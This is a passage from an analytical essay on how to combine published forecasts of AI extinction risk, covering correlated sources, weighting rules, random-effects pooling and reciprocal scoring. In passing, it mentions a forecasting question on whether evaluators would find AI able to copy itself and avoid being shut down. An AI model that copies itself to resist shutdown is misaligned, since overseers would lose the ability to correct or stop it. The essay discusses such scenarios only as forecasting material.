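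Members of this community probably make up only a small part of the AI Impacts samples. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the share who work professionally on AI extinction risk. It acknowledges that such people are probably more likely to take part, and a few of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited.

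LEAP's organisers recruited experts more broadly, looking for the prominent people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues found that these experts and the superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a median 70% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, slightly above the experts' 62%. In the XPT, by contrast, the AI experts' figure for extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Recruitment may explain this difference between the studies, but their questions are too different to show that it does. The LEAP result still shows that AI experts aren't always the more worried group.

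For their adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues explicitly looked for concerned participants who they expected would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, so recruitment affected that group's estimates. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. They asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The two groups then argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

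The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups still did not overlap at the end, when the highest sceptic estimate was 2% and the lowest concerned estimate was 2.4%. The arithmetic mean of the final medians is about 10%, which matches the median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey only by coincidence. The 10% comes from inviting equal numbers of sceptics and concerned people, and weighting the sceptics three to one would give 5%.

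Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the lasting disagreement. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap.

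The groups agreed about some long-range developments. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. For severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance. But they disagreed about timing. The sceptics' median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

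The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Averaging works best when each source has information the others lack, but these two groups had spent eight weeks exchanging what they knew. Most of the remaining gap therefore probably came from how they interpreted the same evidence. Averaging their estimates gives a compromise between two outlooks, and including more people with either outlook would add little information.

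Forecasters within each group also depend on each other. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one very informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as evidence rather than just trying to fit in. But if ten people partly rely on one another's judgment, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

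### How much correlated sources are worth

The cost of dependence can be calculated if the sources are equally variable and every pair has the same correlation. Let s² be the variance of each source's error, which is roughly the average squared error, let k be the number of sources, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The variance of their arithmetic mean is:

(s²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

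With independent sources, r is zero and only s²/k remains. The number of independent sources that would be as precise as these k correlated ones is therefore:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Four sources with a correlation of 0.6 provide as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent sources. If each typically misses by 10 percentage points, their mean misses by 8.4 points, compared with 5 if they were independent. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 that adding sources cannot raise the equivalent number of independent sources above 1/r, where r is the correlation.

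| Correlation | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Nobody knows the correlation among the AI sources. Estimating it would require many questions that all of them answered and that have since been resolved. Even then, the correlation on questions about, say, AI benchmarks might not apply to extinction.

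We can't infer the correlation between sources from the spread of their estimates, because an error they all share shifts every estimate equally. Close agreement can therefore make an average look much more precise than it is. Suppose four sources have a correlation of 0.6 and the standard deviation of their estimates is 4 points. Someone who assumes independence would divide 4 by the square root of the number of sources and report a standard error of 2 points, but the true standard error is 5.3 points.

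In an online exchange about prediction markets on AI risk, one participant noted that Metaculus, Manifold and surveys of researchers all gave 5 to 10%, and took this as a sign that none of the methods was badly flawed. Another replied that the agreement only showed that the methods were highly correlated. The first participant had also cited a Metaculus finding that about ten forecasters provide most of the benefit of a large crowd, and argued that surveying ten randomly chosen AI experts would be almost as good as a full market. That may be true, but the survey would also reproduce any mistake that AI experts have in common.

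Suppose, for illustration, that a sound method has an 80% chance of giving an answer between 5% and 10%, and a flawed method has a 20% chance. One answer in that range multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If three methods are either all sound or all flawed but otherwise independent, three such answers multiply the odds that they are sound by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If two of the methods are copies of the third, the factor is still 4.

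The sources are not fully independent. Users of Metaculus and Manifold can read the surveys before they forecast. Leo Gao's Manifold market asked traders to predict survey results, so its agreement with the surveys provides no separate evidence about extinction. Agreement between methods can still rule out some errors that affect only one of them, such as a badly worded question. But the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far below the range of the others.

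### Correcting for the overlap

The most direct correction is to remove duplicate respondents, which requires knowing who they are. Organisers usually know who took part, so the organisers of two surveys could privately compare lists and keep one answer per person. They would have to choose which answer to keep, and the two answers might be to different questions. Preventing duplicates in advance is easier. For the 2022 survey, the team randomly divided the authors from two conferences between its own survey and another group's, so that most people would be invited to only one. Removing duplicates does not correct for respondents having read the same work or belonging to the same community, which probably matters more.

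Another option is to give each related source less weight. If the correlations are known, the best weights minimise the variance of the weighted average. Suppose three sources are equally variable, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. Each of the first two gets a score of 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.556, and the third gets 1. Dividing these scores by their total, 2.111, gives weights of 26%, 26% and 47%.

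Weighting the sources this way improves accuracy only slightly. If each source is typically off by 10 points, the weighted average is off by 6.9 points, compared with 7.1 for equal weights. Counting the two related sources as one, so that each gets 25% and the third gets 50%, also gives 6.9. Someone who knows only that two sources are closely related can therefore do almost as well as someone who knows the exact correlation.

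The XPT's two groups are natural candidates to count as one source, since they read the same material and argued in the same tournament. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of their extinction figures (0.38% and 3%) and Metaculus's (about 3%) is 2.1%. Giving the two XPT groups the combined weight of one source raises the mean to 2.3%. The adversarial collaboration's sceptics should not count as a separate source, because the XPT already includes them.

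Anyone merging sources still has to decide which ones belong together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the XPT and LEAP, but the two took place almost four years apart and may have few experts in common. Merging them because they have the same organiser would discard much of what LEAP adds.

Calculated weights can also be badly wrong when the sources differ in precision. Suppose one source typically misses by 10 points and another by 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The minimum-variance weights are then 133% for the first and −33% for the second. If the first estimates the risk at 5% and the second at 20%, the weighted average is 0%, which is below both estimates. The negative weight makes mathematical sense, since the noisier source helps to reveal the error that both share, but it is unreliable without good data on the correlation. If the correlation is really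 0.5, the noisier source should get no weight, and the average is 5%.

In 2019, Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a different correction that doesn't require knowing the correlation. Each respondent gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's. Suppose everyone has read a report that puts the risk at 5%, and each person also has private evidence, which points to 1% on average. If they weight the two equally, their mean answer is 3%. When predicting the others' average, they know that everyone has read the report, but their best guess about the others' private evidence is their own answer, which averages 3%. The mean prediction is therefore halfway between 5% and 3%, or 4%.

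The prediction is closer to the shared report than the answers are, so the gap between the two reveals which way the report has pulled the answers. The simplest version of the correction moves the mean answer by the same distance in the opposite direction:

corrected estimate = mean answer + (mean answer − mean prediction)

In the example, this gives 3% + (3% − 4%) = 2%. The correction is conservative, because the private evidence alone implies 1%, and a large group's private evidence should count for more than a single report.

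Among the sources in the table, only the XPT is known to have collected such predictions, since reciprocal scoring required them. But the method assumes that people predict others' answers sensibly, and the XPT participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This mistake would lower the corrected figure even if the participants had read nothing in common. The corrected figure can also fall below zero when the estimates are tiny. For example, a mean answer of 0.4% with a mean prediction of 1% would give −0.2%.

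AI Impacts could collect the same data by asking respondents to predict the survey's average answer. But its invitations link to the results of earlier rounds, so some respondents will have seen them and may just repeat the last published figure.

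## One vote per source, or weight by size?

Averaging sources requires weights, even when the sources share no respondents and draw on no common reading. The two simplest rules are equal-source weighting, which gives every source one vote, and size weighting, which counts each source in proportion to its number of respondents. Leo Gao chose size weighting for his market on the views of AI researchers. The choice matters because the sources range from 11 respondents to more than a thousand.

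Four of the published figures are enough to show the effect of weighting: the medians of the two XPT groups, the median on AI Impacts' general question in 2023, and Samotsvety's takeover figure. These figures describe different events, so pooling them illustrates the weights but does not estimate the risk. The pooled results are simple arithmetic on the published figures, and no source has published them.

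| Source | Estimate | Respondents | Equal votes | Square root of size | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 88 | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | 29 | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| AI Impacts 2023 | 5% | 1,321 | 25% | 67% | 91% |
| Samotsvety | 25% | 11 | 25% | 6% | 0.8% |
| **Arithmetic mean (calculated)** | | | 8.3% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| **Log-odds pool (calculated)** | | | 3.7% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
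| **Median (calculated)** | | | 4.0% | 5% | 5% |

Under size weighting, the survey has 91% of the weight, so both averages are close to its 5% estimate. A weighted median would be 5% regardless of the other estimates, because any source with more than half the weight determines the median.

Weighting by the square root of size is a compromise between equal votes and size weights, but its result can fall outside the range between theirs. Its log-odds pool is 3.4%, lower than both the 3.7% from equal votes and the 4.3% from size weights. It is lower than the equal-vote figure because moving to square roots cuts the weight on the highest estimate, Samotsvety's, from 25% to 6%, while the weight on the lowest, the superforecasters', falls only to 17%.

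### The case for counting respondents

If the four sources were random samples from one large population, a source's average of n answers would have a sampling variance of s²/n, where s² is the variance of individual answers. Weighting each source by n would then minimise the variance of the combined average. This is the same as averaging all 1,449 respondents' answers together, so every respondent counts equally. If each source gets one vote instead, each member of Samotsvety counts as much as 120 surveyed researchers.

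Small sources are unstable. After the XPT, 78 of the superforecasters and 21 of the AI experts answered a follow-up survey. Hadshar reports that their tournament medians were 0.225% and 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. Using these medians in the example lowers the equal-vote log-odds pool from 3.7% to 2.9%, so leaving out 18 people reduces the combined figure by about a fifth. The size-weighted pool falls only from 4.3% to 4.2%. The people who skipped the follow-up may not be typical, but an equal-vote pool that depends this much on 18 people is fragile.

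Size weighting is also hard to manipulate by regrouping. If an organiser reports one sample of 1,000 people as ten samples of 100, the total weight stays the same. With equal votes, the sample would get ten votes instead of one.

These arguments are strongest when the sources sample the same kind of people with the same question. Gao's rule was reasonable in this respect, since he meant to average only surveys of AI researchers. Combining two rounds of the AI Impacts survey by headcount would also be reasonable for someone who wanted an average over both years.

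### The case against

A larger sample measures the opinion of one population more precisely, but it doesn't make that opinion more accurate. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, for example, 149 people answered the general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. In 2023, the team invited authors from six venues instead of two, and 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues say that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. The larger sample did narrow the 95% range around the mean, from about 3.5 points either way in 2022 to about 1.2 in 2023.

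If the example uses the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, the size-weighted log-odds pool is 2.3%. With the 2023 round it is 4.3%, although the survey's median is 5% in both. The pool nearly doubles because AI Impacts sent more invitations in 2023. Equal votes give 3.7% with either round.

The number of people who answer a question also depends on how the organisers divide respondents among questions. AI Impacts had 2,778 respondents in 2023 but showed the general extinction question to only some of them, partly based on how important it considered each question. If everyone had answered it, weighting by size would have given the survey about twice as much weight relative to the other sources, even though AI researchers would have known no more about the risk.

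In a survey this big, sampling error is usually a smaller problem than the way a question is asked. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents gave the years in which they expected the chance to reach set levels, including 50%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. With 1,714 respondents, chance can't explain a difference that large, and more respondents would only have made both estimates more precise. The researchers didn't know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight when they combined them, and the same reasoning supports giving each source one vote.

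A larger sample doesn't fix gaps in recruitment either. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it recruits from. Inviting another 20,000 authors from those venues wouldn't close that gap.

The benefit of a larger survey runs out quickly. Suppose AI researchers as a group are wrong by 10 percentage points. Their individual answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the mean of 1,321 answers has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. The total typical error is √(10² + 0.6²), or 10.02 points. With only 11 respondents from the same group, the sampling error would be 6.9 points and the total 12.2. The larger survey has 120 times as many respondents but is far from 120 times as informative.

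The sources also can't be samples from one population, which the argument for size weighting requires them to be. By the quartiles that Hanania reports, roughly a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less. About 22 of 88 people drawn at random from the same population would do so, but about 66 of the XPT's 88 superforecasters did. The two groups answered different questions in different years, but the gap is about ten times larger than chance would typically produce. Averaging the two groups by headcount therefore weights two separate opinions by how many people each study recruited.

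Size weighting is worst when the respondents aren't independent judges. Kauk got a median of 10% from language models, and the sample size could be counted as 33 developers, 241 models or 3,220 valid answers. Adding this median to the example as a fifth source raises the size-weighted arithmetic mean from 4.8% to 4.9% if developers count as respondents, 5.6% if models do, and 8.4% if every answer does. Kauk says the answers are not independent judgments, so even 33 may be too high a count.

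Weighting sources directly by the inverse of their sampling variance would make this worse, because agreement within a group lowers its sampling error even if everyone copied the same figure. The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers' 23. Sampling variance depends on the square of the standard deviation, so each model would count as much as 25 researchers, and the 241 models would outweigh the 1,321 researchers by more than four to one.

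Equal votes handle this case better but let anyone who runs a small poll shift the result. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book talk, whose median estimate before the talk was about 50%. Adding this survey raises the equal-vote arithmetic mean from 8.3% to 16.7% and the log-odds pool from 3.7% to 6.8%. Under size weights, the two averages rise less, to 7.4% and 5.1%. Both rules give the 89 audience members the same or nearly the same total weight as a panel of 88 tested forecasters.

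Giving each source one vote is still the better starting point for these sources, because the differences between the groups are much larger than the sampling errors that size weighting corrects. But it requires separate rules for which polls to include and what counts as one source.

### Drawing the boundaries

The example gives the XPT two votes, one for each of its groups, although both groups argued in the same tournament. If the XPT gets one vote, split evenly between the groups, the equal-vote log-odds pool rises from 3.7% to 5.4% and the arithmetic mean from 8.3% to 10.6%. Both rise because the XPT groups gave the two lowest estimates, and their combined weight falls from half to a third.

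Counting the XPT as one source still requires choosing a single figure for it. Splitting its vote between the two groups by headcount gives the superforecasters three quarters of it, and the final pool is 4.6% instead of 5.4%. A third option is to use the median of all tournament respondents, including experts on other dangers. That median was about 1%, excluding answers of exactly zero, and gives a final pool of 5.3%.

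The survey could also be given more than one vote. Its three wordings went to different people, and counting each as a source brings the total to six votes and raises the log-odds pool from 3.7% to 4.6%. Few people would defend giving three votes to one survey with one team and one invitation list, but the argument for giving the XPT two votes is similar, since those also come from different people in one project.

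Another possibility is to group the sources by profession. The XPT's AI experts and the surveyed researchers both know AI, while the superforecasters and Samotsvety's members are mainly forecasters. If each profession gets one vote and headcount determines the weights within it, the log-odds pool drops to 1.8%:

| Who gets a vote | Log-odds pool (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Two professions, weighted by headcount within each | 1.8% |
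| Four sources | 3.7% |
| Six sources, with three versions of the survey question | 4.6% |
| Three sources, with the XPT's vote divided by headcount | 4.6% |
| Three sources, with the XPT's vote divided equally | 5.4% |

The highest result is three times the lowest, even though every row uses the rule of one vote per source or group, so the result depends on how the sources are grouped. Grouping by profession puts the 0.38% and 25% estimates in one group, where the 88 superforecasters almost completely outvote the 11 members of Samotsvety. Weighting by size within a group makes sense only if its members were sampled from something like the same population, and these two sources plainly were not.

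The best protection is to define what counts as one source before combining any numbers, using a rule that ignores the estimates. One vote per project is a reasonable rule, since people in one project usually answer the same question after seeing the same material. It gives the XPT and the survey one vote each. One vote per population is also defensible, but anyone who prefers it would have to explain why two panels of AI experts need separate votes. Publishing the result under both rules would let readers see how much the choice affects the combined figure.

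Size weighting avoids this problem in theory. Merging the two XPT groups by headcount doesn't change the size-weighted average, because their combined weight and their contribution to the total stay the same. In practice, though, size weighting lets one survey dominate the average.

### The survey's average and its date

When one source holds 91% of the weight, the combined figure depends heavily on how that source is summarised. Replacing the survey's 5% median with its 16.2% mean raises the size-weighted arithmetic mean from 4.8% to 15.0%, and the size-weighted log-odds pool from 4.3% to 12.8%. With equal votes, the same replacement causes much smaller increases, to 11.1% for the arithmetic mean and 5.0% for the log-odds pool.

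The survey's mean of 16.2% is arguably the right input for size weighting. The usual reason to weight by size is to count every respondent equally, and the average answer of all 1,449 respondents has to be calculated from each source's mean, not its median. The survey's 1,321 respondents averaged 16.2%, so the overall average is at least 14.8%, even if everyone else answered zero. The 4.8% is therefore not the respondents' average answer.

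A size-weighted mean of medians gives neither the mean nor the median opinion of the 1,449 people, although in this example it happens to lie close to the median. Finding the actual median would require sorting all their individual answers. It would probably be about 5%, because the 128 people outside the survey can't move the median very far, and many researchers gave round numbers. Gao faced the same problem and chose means, which suits his rule.

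The survey's date matters in the same way. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio gives only a combined count of 1,489 respondents for the three wordings. In 2023, about half of the answers were to the general wording, and the same share in 2024 would be roughly 745. The ranges in the table run from the result with 745 respondents to the result with 1,489.

| Survey round in the example | Equal votes, arithmetic mean | Equal votes, log-odds pool | Size weights, arithmetic mean | Size weights, log-odds pool |
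|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, median 5% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 2023, median 5% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 2024, median 10% | 9.6% | 4.4% | 9.0–9.5% | 7.1–8.3% |

Replacing the 2023 survey round with the 2024 round nearly doubles the size-weighted arithmetic mean but raises the equal-vote mean by 1.3 percentage points. Size weighting puts almost all the weight on the survey of AI researchers, so its mean almost completely reflects the latest round. Equal votes keep three quarters of the weight on forecasts from 2022.

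Only the 2022 row compares people who answered in the same year; the 2023 and 2024 rows combine answers from different years. Size weighting gives the largest group the most influence, but in the 2022 row the size-weighted log-odds pool is unexpectedly lower than the equal-weight pool, because the second-largest group, the 88 superforecasters, makes up almost a third of the 277 respondents.

### Platforms have no headcount

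Size weighting doesn't suit a prediction platform such as Metaculus because there is no clear number of people behind its figure. A survey respondent answers once, but a platform user may forecast once and never return, or revise the same forecast dozens of times. Counting everyone who has ever forecast includes people who may have changed their minds years ago, while counting only recently active users leaves out people who still agree with their old forecasts. Metaculus itself doesn't weight all users equally, since its running figure gives newer forecasts more weight.

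The choice of count would change the combined figure. Suppose the platform's 3% from March 2026 joins the four sources in the example. The size-weighted arithmetic mean is 4.7% if the platform counts as 100 people and 3.8% if it counts as 2,000. At 2,000, the platform has more weight than the other four sources together. Popular questions attract more users, so the platform's weight would depend partly on how prominently it displayed the question.

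Giving each source one vote removes the need to count participants, but Metaculus must still be represented by a single figure. Adding the 0.3% from its direct question on human extinction to the four sources gives an equal-vote log-odds pool of 2.2%, while adding the 3% instead gives 3.5%. Giving each Metaculus question its own vote would be worse, because the same users can answer all of them and anyone can propose another.

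People in the other sources can also forecast on a platform. A member of Samotsvety, a superforecaster and a surveyed researcher can all have accounts, and nobody outside the company can remove their forecasts from the platform's figure. Giving the platform one vote, based on a question chosen in advance and read on a stated day, is probably the least bad solution. This treats the platform as a single summary of public forecasting, without assuming how many people it represents.

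### Allowing for both kinds of error

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they combine trials of a treatment. A trial with 5,000 patients has less sampling error than one with 50, but the treatment may also work differently in different hospitals, so the large trial can't settle the question alone. In 1986 the biostatisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published a method, now standard in medicine, that allows for both. It is called a random-effects model, and it gives each source this weight:

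weight = 1 / (s²/n + t²)

Each source's weight is proportional to 1/(s²/n + t²), where s² is the variance of individual answers within the source, n is the number of respondents, and t² is the variance between sources. The sampling error, s²/n, shrinks as n grows, while t² is the same for every source. If t² is zero, the weights are proportional to size. If t² is very large, the sampling errors hardly matter and every source has almost the same weight.

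The method works best with the log-odds of the four estimates, because raw probabilities near zero are too bunched together. The log-odds are −5.57 for the superforecasters, −3.48 for the AI experts, −2.94 for the survey and −1.10 for Samotsvety. Their variance is about 3.4, which serves as a first estimate of t². For the spread within a source, a standard deviation of 2 is a reasonable round number, so s² is 4. The survey and Samotsvety then get these weights:

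AI Impacts: 1 / (4/1,321 + 3.4) = 1 / 3.403 = 0.294

Samotsvety: 1 / (4/11 + 3.4) = 1 / 3.764 = 0.266

The survey counts about 1.1 times as much as Samotsvety, compared with 120 times under size weighting. The weights are 26% for the superforecasters, 25% for the AI experts, 26% for the survey and 23% for Samotsvety. The pooled estimate is 3.5%, slightly below the 3.7% from equal votes, because Samotsvety, which has the highest estimate, loses the most weight.

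The result barely depends on s. The 2024 survey's quartiles are 1% and 25%, which are 3.5 apart in log-odds. The middle half of a bell-shaped distribution spans about 1.35 standard deviations, so s would be 3.5/1.35, or 2.6. Using 2.6 for every source lowers the pooled estimate from 3.5% to 3.4% and gives the survey 1.2 times as much weight as Samotsvety.

The 3.4 is slightly too high as an estimate of t², since chance in choosing respondents also pushes the estimates apart. DerSimonian and Laird's own formula removes this part:

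t² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (W − V/W)

In this formula, k is the number of sources. Each source has a preliminary weight of n/s², W is the sum of these weights, and V is the sum of their squares. Q measures the disagreement. To calculate it, one takes each source's distance from the size-weighted average, squares it, multiplies it by the source's preliminary weight, and adds up the results. If all four sources were measuring the same opinion, Q would be about 3. It is 154, so chance differences between samples explain almost none of the disagreement:

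t² = (154 − 3) / 59.7 = 2.5

With 2.5 instead of 3.4, the pool is still 3.5%.

The bigger difference is in the uncertainty. Size weighting assumes that t² is zero, so it produces a 95% range of 3.9% to 4.8% around its log-odds pool of 4.3%. That range excludes all four estimates that went into it. The random-effects range, with t² at 3.4, is 0.6% to 19%. The usual correction for having so few sources widens it to between 0.2% and 42%. Anyone who publishes the 3.5% should publish this range with it, because the point estimate is close to the equal-vote result and the range is the main thing the method adds.

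With random-effects weights, the unknown number of Metaculus forecasters also hardly matters. The platform's weight would differ by about 1% between a question with 100 forecasters and one with 2,000. But extra respondents add little weight once s²/n is smaller than t², which here happens with the second respondent. As a result, one person chosen at random from a new group would count almost half as much as the survey of 1,321 researchers, and three such people from three different groups would outweigh it. This weighting relies on each of them telling us something about a new population, which is a strong assumption to make about one person.

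The method also assumes that the sources are random draws from a wider population, whose estimates are scattered around a common centre. These assumptions suit medicine better than forecasts of extinction. In medicine, the population might be all the hospitals where doctors could use a treatment, and the average effect across them is worth knowing. For AI risk, it would have to be something like all the groups that anyone might ask. The centre of their opinions may not be near the true risk, and it would move if people polled more groups of one kind.

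The four sources are also not a random sample. The XPT recruited superforecasters and experts to compare the two groups, and Samotsvety answered partly because a funder had asked. Including the most sceptical group and one of the most worried, to show the full spread of opinion, raises t². That increase comes from the choice of sources, but the formula uses t² as an estimate of how much such groups disagree in general.

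Four sources are too few to estimate t² well. Even if they were independent random draws from a normal distribution, their variance of 3.4 would be compatible with a true value from about 1.1 to 47. The weights are less uncertain than that range suggests. At the low end, the survey would count only 1.3 times as much as Samotsvety, and the pooled estimate would be about 3.3%. The formula also has no term for the correlation between the XPT's two groups, which aren't independent.

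The choice of sources affects the result much more than the choice among these weights. Dropping Samotsvety lowers the random-effects pool from 3.5% to 1.8%, and dropping the superforecasters raises it to 7.1%. With all four sources, the log-odds pool stays between 3.4% and 4.3% whether the weights are equal, based on size or its square root, or set by random effects.

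## Should better forecasters count for more?

Unlike equal votes or weighting by size, quality weighting counts each source according to its judged accuracy, effort or expertise, so a careful team can outweigh a large survey. It is the best rule for anyone who knows which sources are better.

The table combines the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% with Samotsvety's 25% to show how much the combined figure depends on that knowledge. Again, the combination is only meant to illustrate the weights.

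| Weight on Samotsvety | Arithmetic mean (calculated) | Log-odds pool (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Weighting the superforecasters three times as heavily as Samotsvety gives an arithmetic mean of 6.5%, and reversing the weights gives 18.8%. Under log-odds pooling, the second weighting gives a figure more than eight times as high as the first.

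### Lifland's ranking

Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, published a preference of this kind in 2022, alongside the team's forecasts. He ranked estimates of AI risk by how much weight he gives them when he defers to others:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who has modelled when transformative AI will arrive
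2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters
4. Individual AI experts with great judgment who have not spent much time on the question
5. Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers

He was least sure about the experts in fourth place, who he thought might belong as high as second. First place went to individuals, so Samotsvety ranks highest among the sources that could go into a pool. Including those individuals wouldn't necessarily raise the result. Carlsmith's report originally gave a risk of about 5% by 2070, and Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

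Lifland gave Metaculus little weight because it rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and because anyone with an account can take part. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He thought that most AI experts have poor and inconsistent views about the risk, because they don't see forecasting it as part of their job. The researchers' dates for automating every task were very different from their dates for automating every occupation, which supports his claim of inconsistency.

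Grace and colleagues concede that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and they see signs that the answers are inaccurate. But they point out that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. They recommend using the survey together with other evidence, including the views of expert forecasters.

One of Lifland's replies to readers shows roughly what he meant by "little weight". He had put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, provided no other catastrophe comes first, and a reader asked what survey result would move him by 10 percentage points. He said it would take an average of about 10% from researchers who still seemed very inconsistent, or about 25% from researchers who seemed somewhat consistent, but warned that he hadn't thought about these numbers for long. If he takes a weighted average of his own figure and the survey's, a move from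 80% to 70% implies a weight of 10/70, or 14%, on the very inconsistent researchers and 10/55, or 18%, on the somewhat consistent ones.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs forecasting contests, seems to have given the XPT more weight than that. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he lowers his estimate of AI extinction risk from 33% to 20–25% after reading the tournament's results. If he took the AI experts' 3% as the tournament's answer, he gave it a weight of 27–43%.

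Lifland admitted that he was biased in ranking his own team above superforecasters, but said that personal experience made him fairly confident. He and two other members held three of the top four places on the platform INFER, ahead of every superforecaster there. He also named two cases in which he had criticised superforecasters' predictions in advance. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that it would not invade, while he gave 55%. During the Delta wave of COVID-19, they gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of new cases would pass 140,000, and the median peaked at about 150,000. He had also thought their 2% chance of it passing 210,000 was far too low, but it never got that high, and he called the episode weak evidence.

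One reader objected that it is easy to find a few bad forecasts from any good group, and that a fair comparison needs questions chosen beforehand. Lifland agreed, but said that most superforecaster predictions are private. A superforecaster in the discussion agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, since nothing rewards them for studying every question deeply. This comment supports ranking sources by effort, but it doesn't show how much more accurate Samotsvety is.

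### Paying forecasters to predict each other

When a reader asked why the XPT and Samotsvety disagreed so much, someone from the XPT's side gave three reasons to prefer the tournament: it had a larger sample, it offered incentives for accuracy, and the participants who scored best gave the lowest estimates. In Samotsvety's favor, the same person guessed that its members had spent longer thinking about the question and knew more about the technology. A larger sample doesn't make a group's opinion more accurate, so the case for the XPT depends on its incentives and scores, both of which came from reciprocal scoring for long-range questions.

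In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to score forecasts on questions whose answers nobody can check in time. The organisers divide good forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median. If the members of the other team are careful and want to be right, the best way to predict their median is to work out the true answer.

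In one example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three give the same answer. They can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They could therefore all win without doing the serious modelling. But if everyone knows that one of them always does it, the other two have to do it as well to win. This assumes that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. In the XPT, the estimates of superforecasters and AI experts still differed by a factor of eight after months of work.

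Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. A forecaster cares about the truth to a degree a and about the prize to a degree b, and her best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (a × her own best estimate + b × the average she expects from the others) / (a + b)

Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for predicting the average of the others' estimates. If everyone's information is scattered evenly around the truth, her own best estimate is also her best guess of that average, so she gives it honestly. But if everyone's information is too high by the same amount, she would still give her own best estimate and would be rewarded for sharing the error. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward effort, but it can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes.

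Rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters did well in a test with questions that resolved within four weeks. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The organisers randomly assigned them to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy, for matching the panel, or by lottery. On a scale where lower is better and one unit is the standard deviation of the lottery group, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

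The 17 superforecasters who took the same survey had a median score of −0.87, better than any of the three groups. They also spent a median of 135 minutes on it, about three times as long as the others, so their better score may reflect effort as well as skill. Matching their forecasts was a good way to be accurate because they were good at forecasting the following month, but nobody knows whether they are good at forecasting 2100.

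In the XPT, participants' reciprocal scores depended only on their predictions of the others' answers, which they gave separately from their own forecasts. They could therefore earn a high score just by understanding the other participants.

According to Hadshar, the top fifth of superforecasters on this score had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts, but that fifth was only five people. Using only the top scorers would divide the superforecasters' figure by about four and the experts' by more than twelve.

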